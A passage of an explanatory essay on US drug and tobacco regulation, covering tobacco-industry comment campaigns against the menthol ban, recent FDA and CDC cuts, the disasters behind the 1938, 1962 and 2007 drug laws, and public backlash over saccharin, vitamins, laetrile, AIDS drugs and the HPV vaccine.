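Menthol numbs the throat, which makes smoke easier for beginners to inhale. Menthols make up more than a third of American cigarette sales, and about 80 percent of Black smokers use them. The FDA's proposed ban applied only to manufacturers and sellers, but it came to look like a rule on users because opponents warned that it would lead police to harass Black smokers. They cited Eric Garner, who died in 2014 when New York police tried to arrest him for selling untaxed cigarettes. Some of the law enforcement and civil rights groups making this case at the White House had received tobacco money, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Researchers found no such policing problem after Canada and the European Union banned menthols, though that may not show how American police would act.

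The companies also emailed their customers. One Michigan smoker interviewed by STAT, a health news site, supported the ban but received an email from Marlboro urging her to speak out against it. In *Public Comments and Federal Rulemaking for Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars*, Villanti, Tomaino and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 175,285 comments the FDA received on the menthol rule. Form letters made up 97 percent, and 44 percent of all comments contained material tied to a particular tobacco company. But 96 percent of the 3,342 unique comments also opposed the ban. Their most common theme was lost sales and revenue, which suggests many came from people who sell cigarettes. Like the letters about the seat-belt interlock, the comments are a poor measure of wider public opinion.

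In April 2024 the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, postponed the menthol cigarette ban indefinitely, citing the volume of comments. But the FDA had already sent a final rule to the White House in 2023, according to Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban*. President Joe Biden was then running for re-election and needed Black voters, so the comments were probably more an excuse than a reason. Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in January 2025.

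### Cuts since 2025

On April 1, 2025, the health department eliminated the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and made deep cuts to the FDA's tobacco center. By April 2026 the FDA had reinstated the vast majority of its tobacco staff, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*, but the CDC office remained closed. The office had sent most of its budget to the states, and many state programs laid off staff when the money stopped, the Partnership to End Addiction reports.

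Congress did not agree to these cuts and set aside $246.5 million for the CDC's tobacco work in 2026, according to a letter to the agency from ACS CAN (2026), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm. The law required the department to keep enough staff to do the mandated work but did not say how many. In August, Fortune (2026) still listed the smoking office among dozens of CDC programs that had funding but few or no staff.

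The FDA's power to review new products is also under pressure. In May 2026 the agency decided to let companies launch certain vapes and nicotine pouches before it had fully vetted them. Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy the night before it came out, and that the public had no chance to comment. Pediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to stop the policy. In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusal of more than 1.2 million flavored vaping products, ruling that the agency had unlawfully imposed what amounted to a ban, according to Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026). Another appeals court upheld a delay to the graphic warnings the FDA wants on cigarette packs, according to Law360's *5th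 Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

The 2009 act remains law, but its review of new products works only if officials are willing to refuse some. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* describes how the vaping and pouch subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds and of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, are asking a court to strike down the FDA's product-review rule. They complain that slow reviews hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. On September 28 the FDA (2026) said it intended to evaluate changes to the review system.

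## Why did drug disasters lead to lasting law?

The FDA's authority over medicines rests mainly on laws of 1938 and 1962. Congress passed each within a year of the public learning about a drug disaster, and both remain in force. The agency gained power over cigarettes only in 2009 and still has trouble using it.

### What the 1906 law allowed

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the first general federal law on medicines, dealt mostly with labels. Manufacturers had to name their ingredients truthfully but could sell a drug without showing that it was safe or effective, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article on early safety laws. Officials could act only once a product was on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims on labels the next year, but prosecutors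 had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

After Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, FDA officials pressed for a new law. They assembled an exhibit of products that the old law allowed, and a reporter named it "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes; an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman; and Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed people who drank it. The exhibit got attention, but according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, the bill still sat in Congress for five years. It covered food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, so many businesses had some reason to object. By 1937 Congress had settled most of the disputes but still had not passed the bill.

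### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide worked very well against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. In September the company sent out 633 shipments of the raspberry-flavored liquid.

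On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the AMA, whose laboratory identified the poison. Massengill had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but had not mentioned that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how they went through thousands of order slips and tracked down 200 traveling salesmen, one of whom talked only after state authorities jailed him. An inspector in South Carolina found a bottle on a lumber worker's grave, where the family had left it by custom with his other sickroom things.

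The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", it would have broken no law. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained publicly about having to rely on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and said the only remedy was a law requiring medicines to be safe. The company's owner said the firm had made no manufacturing error and that he felt no responsibility for the deaths. A mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's screams and asked him to stop such drugs from reaching other children.

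### What the deaths changed in the bill

Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, eight months after the deaths. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the usual explanation of such laws the "tragedy narrative". In this narrative, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with a law. The political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, whom they quote, treats this explanation as an alternative to capture theory.

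The narrative fits the timing in 1938, but it leaves out the five years of work on the bill. Some version would probably have passed within a few years anyway, since the worst quarrels were over. The deaths had more effect on the law's contents than on its passage. Congress added a section requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who drafted later drug bills, said in an interview for the National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), that this section "came in almost accidentally". It proved to be the most important part of the act. The FDA, which had mostly confiscated bad products, now had to evaluate new ones.

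Other medicines had hurt people without getting the bill passed. Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, had caused deaths and blindness for years and was still doing so, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had killed people by damaging their livers. But the elixir's victims died within a few weeks, from one company's product, while newspapers and radio stations warned the whole country to look for the bottles. This is close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and it made the old law hard to defend.

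The new law also addressed the cause of the disaster unusually well. A few animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly, and companies now had to submit safety test results.

### A bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He thought patients paid too much and advertising misled doctors. One of his examples was prednisolone, an arthritis drug that cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and 29.8 cents to buy. The most controversial part of his bill would have changed drug patents to increase competition. By the summer of 1962 the bill was losing momentum.

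Officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which then included the FDA, had their own proposals. Ellenbogen said they had been considering changes to the rules on new drugs long before Kefauver introduced his bill. At the hearings, the department's witnesses suggested ideas that Kefauver then adopted, including a requirement to prove that a drug works. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Ellenbogen, suspected that Kefauver had instead prompted the FDA to act. Ellenbogen firmly denied this, though he had some reason to want the credit, and he conceded that a few provisions, such as larger print for a drug's generic name, came from the senator. Either way, the requirement that drugs must work was in writing before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

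### Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since about 1957. They chose her, the newest reviewer, because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

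In her recollections for the FDA, Kelsey described Merrell's clinical reports as closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the thalidomide application with her also found gaps. They told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and it was still incomplete after the company sent more material. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell had not told the FDA about this side effect. Kelsey asked for more evidence of safety, and because of the nerve damage she also asked whether the drug might affect a fetus. Merrell argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not easily kill themselves with it. Kelsey saw some truth in this but did not accept it as an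 answer.

The application was still pending in November 1961, when German doctors linked thalidomide to an epidemic of babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Kelsey had not predicted this. The drug stayed off the American market because she would not accept poor evidence and because, since 1938, drug companies had been responsible for supplying the evidence.

Merrell withdrew its application the following spring, and the matter drew little attention in the United States until Kefauver alerted the press. On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz under a headline calling Kelsey a "heroine". The story, as Mintz recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, credited her "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing the birth of hundreds or even thousands of deformed children.

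Thousands of Americans were taking thalidomide when Mintz's story appeared, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, though the story made the disaster sound confined to other countries. The 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, and Merrell had sent thalidomide to about 1,200 of them. Kelsey said the company had told many of them that they need not bother much with records. The FDA began a national search for the pills, and President Kennedy warned people to check their medicine cabinets. The agency eventually tied 17 American births to the drug.

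Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on October 2, less than three months after the article, and Kennedy signed it on October 10. McFadyen thought there would probably have been no law without thalidomide.

### What the 1962 law fixed and what it didn't

The new law, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required manufacturers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked. It ended approval by default, so a company could no longer sell a drug until the FDA approved it. Patients in drug trials had to give informed consent. The law also moved control of prescription-drug advertising to the FDA and ordered a review of whether drugs approved since 1938 were effective, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012).

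The best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Ending automatic approval and tightening control of trials were more relevant, and FDA officials had drafted some provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide. But Kelsey had kept the drug from being approved under the old law, and most of the American cases resulted from the loose rules on testing.

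*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* treats both the 1938 and 1962 rules as examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues that animal testing gave false reassurance, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in the offspring of rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. That is a fair objection to trusting one kind of test, though the drug does cause birth defects in rabbits. The objection is much weaker against the 1938 law, because the elixir would have killed test animals. It also doesn't apply to the main contribution of the 1962 law, which was better trials in people.

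Kefauver had set out to increase price competition, but *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to do so. The crisis over deformed babies made it nearly impossible for senators to vote against drug safety, but it gave them no particular reason to weaken patents. Dropping the patent changes probably also made the law easier for drug companies to accept, because they kept the profits that would pay for the new trials.

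### Why the laws lasted

The disasters can explain why Congress acted, but by 1970 few voters were thinking about either of them. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, Carpenter (2010) argues that the agency's power has come mainly from its reputation. Politicians are reluctant to attack an agency that the public trusts, and companies are reluctant to defy it. Its reputation also limits it, because it has to avoid decisions that would damage that trust. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that ordinary people believe the agency has kept them safe and that it "generally 'gets it right'".

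Most scandals expose a regulator's failure, but in 1962 the public learned about the FDA through Kelsey, an official who had been right. *Thalidomide*, a book chapter on the crisis, describes the decision to highlight her role as a key to getting the law passed. Congress was giving more power to an agency that had just used its existing power well. John Swann, an FDA historian, thinks people only then began to expect the government to protect them from bad medicines.

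The story of one stubborn reviewer can mislead, though. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to a single drug, even thalidomide, can hide the role of the institution that reviews it. Kelsey had colleagues who found problems of their own, supervisors who backed her, and a statute that put the burden of proof on Merrell.

This legal burden may matter as much as reputation, as the history of car safety suggests. When NHTSA wanted to require a new safety device, it had to persuade judges that the device was practicable, and carmakers went on selling cars in the meantime. After 1962, a drug company couldn't sell a new drug until it had satisfied the FDA, so delay hurt the company, and the agency didn't need to win a lawsuit to keep the drug off the market. But NHTSA also lost public goodwill over the seat-belt interlock, so the comparison can't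 separate the effects of legal burden and reputation. Reputation also depends partly on the law, because an agency that can reject any new drug is likely to look important.

The law also changed how companies and scientists worked. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, learninghealthadam, a former FDA employee, finds "conceptual power" the most convincing part of Carpenter's book. Carpenter uses the term for the agency's ability to shape the terms in which people think about medicines. After 1962, the FDA wrote into its rules a sequence of small safety trials followed by larger tests of effectiveness, and this became the normal way to develop a drug. Companies built research departments around it, and universities trained people to run the trials. Patashnik thinks investments like these protect a reform.

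Approval also helped the companies that got it, because doctors could trust it more readily than a salesman's claims. For a similar reason, big meatpackers dropped their opposition to federal inspection in 1906 and supported it, provided that taxpayers paid. They wanted to win back customers after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described their plants.

Some reviewers of Carpenter's book have reservations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* praises the history but finds it less helpful in explaining what motivates regulators, and Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* stresses how officials exploited each opening to expand their influence. The second point is compatible with Carpenter's argument, and Campbell's use of the elixir in 1937 illustrates it. The strongest evidence that the laws lasted is that Congress kept their central requirements despite later charges that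 the 1962 law delayed good drugs and despite revolts by patients who wanted faster access.

### Vioxx and the 2007 law

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis and promoted as easier on the stomach than older drugs. The review took about six months, the deadline for important new drugs under a 1992 law that let companies pay fees toward the cost of review in return for quicker decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that flaws in American drug review come more from this law than from greedy companies or inept officials.

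A trial that Merck completed in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could negotiate a label's wording but could not order a change, and the heart data did not appear on the Vioxx label until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of use, and Merck withdrew the drug. Some 20 million Americans had taken it.

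David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that November that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. His superiors disputed the figure, but even a hundredth of it would have been many times the US toll of thalidomide and the elixir. Congress still took almost three years to respond.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 let the agency order changes to labels, require further studies of drugs already on sale and restrict how companies distribute risky ones. It also made companies publish the basic results of more of their trials. These powers addressed the weakness that Vioxx had exposed, so the 2007 law fit its disaster better than the 1962 law had. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug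 is on the market. The 2007 law also left the review deadlines in place and did not require longer trials before approval. It passed as part of a bill renewing the industry's fees, which were about to expire.

Vioxx made a weaker case for new law for several reasons. Heart attacks are common, so no doctor could tell from one patient that the drug was to blame, whereas the harm to a thalidomide baby or a child poisoned by the elixir was unmistakable. Merck had also ended the immediate danger by withdrawing the drug. The FDA had approved Vioxx, so the most prominent whistleblower was testifying against the agency that would receive any new powers. Congress also had no finished bill waiting in 2004. An expert committee published proposals in 2006 at the FDA's request, and the expiring fees then gave Congress a deadline.

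Congress also had less left to do by 2004. In 1937 a company could legally sell a poisonous drug without testing it, and in 1962 it could still distribute an unapproved drug and keep hardly any records. Vioxx, by contrast, had gone through large trials and a full review. It is hard to say how much of the milder response came from politics and how much from the strength of existing laws.

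## When did the public turn against drug and health regulators?

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 survived, but the FDA lost several fights in the decades after thalidomide, often against the people it meant to protect. Congress overruled the agency on saccharin and vitamins, and many states defied it on laetrile, an ineffective cancer remedy. People with AIDS fought the FDA just as hard and changed how it judged drugs, but the agency kept its power to reject drugs.

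### Saccharin

The FDA banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, and after that most American diet foods and drinks relied on saccharin. In March 1977 the agency proposed to ban saccharin too, because a Canadian study had found bladder cancers in rats fed large doses. The agency had little choice under the Delaney clause, which Congress added to federal food law in 1958. The clause barred any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, no matter how small the risk or how useful the additive.

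Opponents replied that the rats had eaten the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *1977 25 Years Ago* (2002). This made the ban sound ridiculous, but the rats needed a high dose for the experiment to detect a small risk. The FDA estimated that saccharin might cause 1,200 bladder cancers a year, according to Park's *Sack Saccharin* (1977), a defense of the ban. That is about one case for every 180,000 Americans, too small a risk to detect by giving a few hundred rats ordinary doses. Researchers therefore use the results at high doses to estimate the risk at lower ones.

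Diabetics and dieters, who used most of the saccharin, objected loudly. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for the diet-food industry, bought newspaper advertisements against the ban. Within weeks more than 100 members of Congress backed bills to reverse it. In April the FDA offered to let shops sell saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food. But in November Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which stopped the agency from acting against saccharin for 18 months, ordered more studies and required a warning label.

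Congress kept renewing the moratorium on a saccharin ban, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991 after new studies. Congress repealed the warning label in December 2000, after federal scientists had removed saccharin from the government's list of carcinogens. Researchers had found that huge doses give rats tumors through a change in their urine that doesn't happen in people. The critics were right that the dose mattered, though nobody could have known this in 1977.

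Like the seat-belt interlock rule, the saccharin ban formally applied to manufacturers, but consumers would have noticed it every day. The backlash had a limited effect on the law, because Congress exempted only saccharin and left the Delaney clause in place.

### Vitamins

The vitamin campaigns took far more away from the FDA. In the 1960s the agency wanted to limit each vitamin tablet to 150 percent of the recommended daily allowance and require labels to state that ordinary food supplies plenty of vitamins. After long hearings it dropped the label statement, but in 1973 it issued the limit, which would have required an expert review for stronger products. Manufacturers immediately turned to Congress, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *The FDA, Vitamins, and the Dietary Supplement Industry* (2008).

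Under the rule, people could still take several tablets, as the biochemist Thomas Jukes pointed out in *Fleecing the Public*, a letter to The Scientist. Jukes recalled that the volume of pro-vitamin mail from voters nevertheless deeply impressed Congress. In 1976 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, won an amendment that barred the FDA from limiting the strength of vitamins or treating them as drugs merely because they were strong. According to Cannon's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 7988* (1976), a White House memo to President Ford, the amendment was part of a bill that also funded heart, lung and blood research, so a veto would have been awkward. In *Letters*, also in The Scientist, William Jarvis wrote that the industry was the amendment's main backer and that consumer groups opposed it. But the industry could not have produced so much mail without customers who cared about the issue.

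In 1989 more than 1,500 people who had taken the supplement tryptophan fell ill with severe muscle pain, and 38 of them died. Similar disasters had led to stricter laws in 1938 and 1962. The FDA examined the whole supplement industry, and health food stores sold its undercover investigators shark cartilage and bee pollen as cancer remedies. But the tryptophan deaths were traced to a manufacturing problem, which made it easier to see them as one producer's mistake than as a reason to test every supplement. Millions of people were also taking vitamins that seemed to do them no harm.

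Supporters of supplements described any new rule as a threat to vitamins. In 1990 Congress required nutrition labels on food and supplements, and the FDA then proposed to demand scientific support for health claims. Health food stores handed out leaflets warning that vitamins would vanish from the shelves unless customers wrote to Congress. One television advertisement showed federal agents raiding the actor Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C. A real raid on a clinic that gave vitamin injections had made national news in 1992. Soon afterwards the co-founder of a Utah health food store took a draft bill to Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Trailblazers and the Fight for Health Freedom*.

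David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, said the agency had "no problem" with most vitamins and only wanted to get rid of "snake-oil salesmen". Senator Barbara Boxer of California still received several thousand letters in two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Fails to Halt Curbs on Vitamin Labels*.

Since 1962, drug companies have had to show that a drug is both safe and effective before selling it. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 reversed that burden for supplements. Companies can sell most of them without showing that they are safe or effective, and the FDA has to prove that a product is dangerous before it can remove it from the market. When reports linked the weight-loss herb ephedra to more than 100 deaths, the agency needed years to build its case and did not ban the herb until 2004. The act is still in force, so a backlash can change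 the law for decades.

### Laetrile

Laetrile is a chemical made from apricot pits that can release cyanide in the body. Promoters called it "vitamin B-17", although it isn't a vitamin. After California authorities arrested a doctor, John Richardson, in 1972 for using laetrile on cancer patients, supporters formed the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy. Its leaders belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right group hostile to government power, and the committee met in bookshops associated with the society, according to SourceWatch's *Committee for Freedom of Choice in Medicine*.

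Two women with cancer told Nevada legislators that laetrile had done them good, and another witness described a cousin who felt much better on it than on chemotherapy, according to the minutes of the Nevada Legislature (1977). By September 1978, 17 states allowed laetrile despite opposition from the AMA and the American Cancer Society, according to *Laetrile*, a law review article. The FDA still barred shipments between states. In June 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) ruled unanimously that federal drug law makes no exception for dying patients.

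In a trial sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, doctors gave laetrile to 178 patients whom standard treatment could no longer help. They reported in 1982 that it had cured nobody, eased no symptoms and did not extend life. Several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning. The trial had no comparison group, but a drug that worked as promised would have shown some effect. Public interest then faded, though many of the state laws were not repealed.

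Doctors had warned patients against laetrile for years without stopping the campaign for it. The trial probably did more to weaken the campaign because supporters' main complaint was that officials had condemned the drug without testing it. Like the motorcyclists who fought helmet laws, laetrile's supporters were a small group who cared intensely, and few other voters cared enough to lobby against them.

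### Did the 1962 law keep good drugs from patients?

Economists and doctors argued that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs, a more serious complaint about the FDA, though it drew fewer letters. In 1973, two years before publishing his study of car safety, Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of about 41 new drugs a year in 1951–62 but only about 16 a year in 1963–70. His model predicted no such fall without the law.

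The fall in new drugs would have been welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing useless drugs as they learned from experience. If useless drugs had been more common before 1962, sales of new drugs should have faded more often then than afterwards. The sales figures showed little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost on balance, by about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescription drugs.

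William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, called the American delay in making new drugs available the "drug lag". He found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

Regulators get blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, which strengthens the critics' case. Everyone can see the victims of a drug that cripples babies, but if the FDA delays a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, the people who die look like ordinary heart patients, and their families never learn that a treatment existed. Officials who want to avoid scandal will therefore tend to approve drugs too slowly. Carpenter's account of the FDA's reputation gives the same reason to worry, since an agency that depends on public trust has the most to fear from visible errors.

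Defenders of the law replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and had occurred in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the number of new drugs produced per dollar of research spending in the United States and Britain. During the 1960s it fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable law for most of the decade. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

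The FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 also weakened Peltzman's argument about useless drugs. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing them, which suggests that sales are a poor test of whether a drug works. Many patients get better without treatment, and the laetrile witnesses show that people can sincerely credit the wrong thing for their improvement.

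Approving drugs quickly could also do harm. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Later trials showed that other drugs of the same type, called beta blockers, do prevent deaths after a heart attack, so although Wardell was wrong about practolol, he was largely right that Americans were waiting too long for drugs like it.

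The lag was probably real and probably led to deaths. It is much less certain that the 1962 law did more harm than good, because Peltzman's study covered only the law's first eight years and could not measure the benefits of the better trials that followed. Peltzman wanted to end the requirement to prove effectiveness, but Congress kept it. The FDA eliminated most of the lag by other means. After companies began paying fees for faster reviews in 1992, new drugs usually reached Americans before Europeans.

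### AIDS and experimental drugs

People who died because of the drug lag rarely knew that a better drug existed. But by the mid-1980s, thousands of people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and many expected to die before the usual trials could finish. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first effective drug against AIDS, after 19 of 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with 1 of 145 on AZT. The result showed how clearly a controlled trial can show that a drug works, and why patients dreaded getting the placebo.

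The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, and it cost up to $10,000 a year. That month activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP). On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested nearly 180 of them.

Some members taught themselves pharmacology and statistics with help from Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how they criticized the trials. Researchers often excluded people who took other medicines, though most patients did. Some volunteers had their capsules analyzed to see whether they were on placebo, and others shared pills so that everyone got some of the real drug. The activists argued that rules patients could not bear to follow produced bad evidence, so changing the rules would help the science too.

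Officials accepted much of this. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who directed federal AIDS research, endorsed a "parallel track" that gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join the ongoing trials. Thousands of people received the drug ddI through such a program. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a rise in the immune cells that HIV destroys. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

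Activists achieved this partly because a task force on reducing regulation, led by Vice President George Bush, also pressed the FDA to speed up, and drug companies wanted quicker decisions. But the activists shaped the details by winning seats on research committees and staying involved after the protests.

Some activists also changed their minds when the evidence changed. In 1993 Concorde, a large European trial, found that giving AZT early raised patients' immune-cell counts but did not help them live longer, so higher counts did not always mean that a drug prolonged life. The next year the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs. Other activists were furious at the proposed delay.

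Campaigners for laetrile and vitamins wanted products to reach the public without proof that they worked, whereas AIDS activists wanted proof sooner and from trials that suited real patients. Drug companies still have to show the FDA that their products work. But some have taken many years to complete the confirmatory trials they promised in return for faster approval, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that these trials be under way before approval.

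### How the HPV vaccine became a political fight

Comparing the hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines can help explain why one health measure divides the public and a similar one doesn't. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B of the liver and HPV of the cervix. Most states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements in the 1990s with little dispute. In 2006 and 2007, legislators in 24 states introduced bills to require the HPV vaccine, but only two passed, in Virginia and the District of Columbia, according to *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010).

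Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, blames the backlash against the HPV vaccine on the way it reached the public. The argument rests on "cultural cognition", people's tendency to match their views of a disputed risk to those that prevail in their own group. They do this partly to stay on good terms with those around them. Being good at reasoning doesn't prevent it, because people can use that skill to defend the group's position.

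In an experiment Kahan and colleagues published in 2010, people who valued traditional gender roles and family autonomy tended to think the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while egalitarians tended to think the opposite. Balanced information pushed them further apart. But people in every group gave great weight to what public health experts thought. On this account, whether a vaccine causes a lasting split depends on whether people see the experts as belonging to one side.

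Kahan and Landrum (2017) trace the backlash against Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*. Merck asked the FDA for fast-track review. Only women faced a risk serious enough to qualify, so the FDA approved the vaccine in June 2006 only for girls and women, and newspapers began to write about a "promiscuity" vaccine. Merck then paid for a campaign to make states require the vaccine for school, working through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights.

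In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that girls get Merck's HPV vaccine before starting middle school. Reporters found that Merck had given about $21,000 to Perry's campaigns, and then that it was funding lobbying for similar mandates in other states. The donations were modest, but they made the order look bought. Merck suspended its lobbying on February 20, and the Texas legislature, which Perry's own party controlled, overturned the order.

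Kahan thinks Merck could have avoided the fight by waiting. The FDA approved the HPV vaccine for boys in 2009, and state health boards, which few voters watch, could then have added it to their vaccine lists as they had added hepatitis B. Parents would have heard about it from their own pediatrician. Religious groups had said they would oppose the vaccine only if states made it compulsory. But Merck could have lost its lead by waiting, because GlaxoSmithKline was about to release a competing vaccine.

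### What news of a controversy does

In *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (2010), Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues tested one part of this argument by showing 598 American adults one of two invented news stories about an HPV vaccine law. Requiring the vaccine had the support of 37.3 percent of those who read that politicians and doctors were united behind the law, but only 22.8 percent of those who read that they were divided, even though that story gave no reasons for the opposition. Support for vaccines in general did not change. The experiment measured opinion only minutes after people read one story. It also can't separate the effect of disagreement among doctors from that of disagreement among politicians, because the story included both.

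Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, separated the two kinds and linked a survey to news coverage in all 50 states. In states with more political coverage of the HPV dispute, people were less supportive of the requirement and of state vaccination programs, and trusted doctors and government less. The coverage may not have caused the distrust, since reporters may have written more about politics where opposition was already strong. In a summary for The Society Pages (2015), Fowler and Gollust added that coverage was not political at first, but once reporters took up the conflict, they kept mentioning it even after states had moved on to milder measures.

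*Effects of politicized media coverage* (Fowler, Nagler and colleagues, 2022) reported a later experiment that found less. It gave 3,012 people news about recommendations on either the HPV vaccine or masks against COVID-19, with some versions stressing controversy, scientific uncertainty or conflict between the parties. All three kinds left readers more confused and upset, but none changed their opinions about policy, and party conflict was no worse than the others. By 2020 most people may already have heard so much political argument about health that one more story made little difference. The HPV stories were also about a recommendation, which people have less reason to resist than a school requirement.

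Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that news of a political fight makes people uneasy, but mixed evidence that it turns them against a policy.

### Problems with comparing two vaccines

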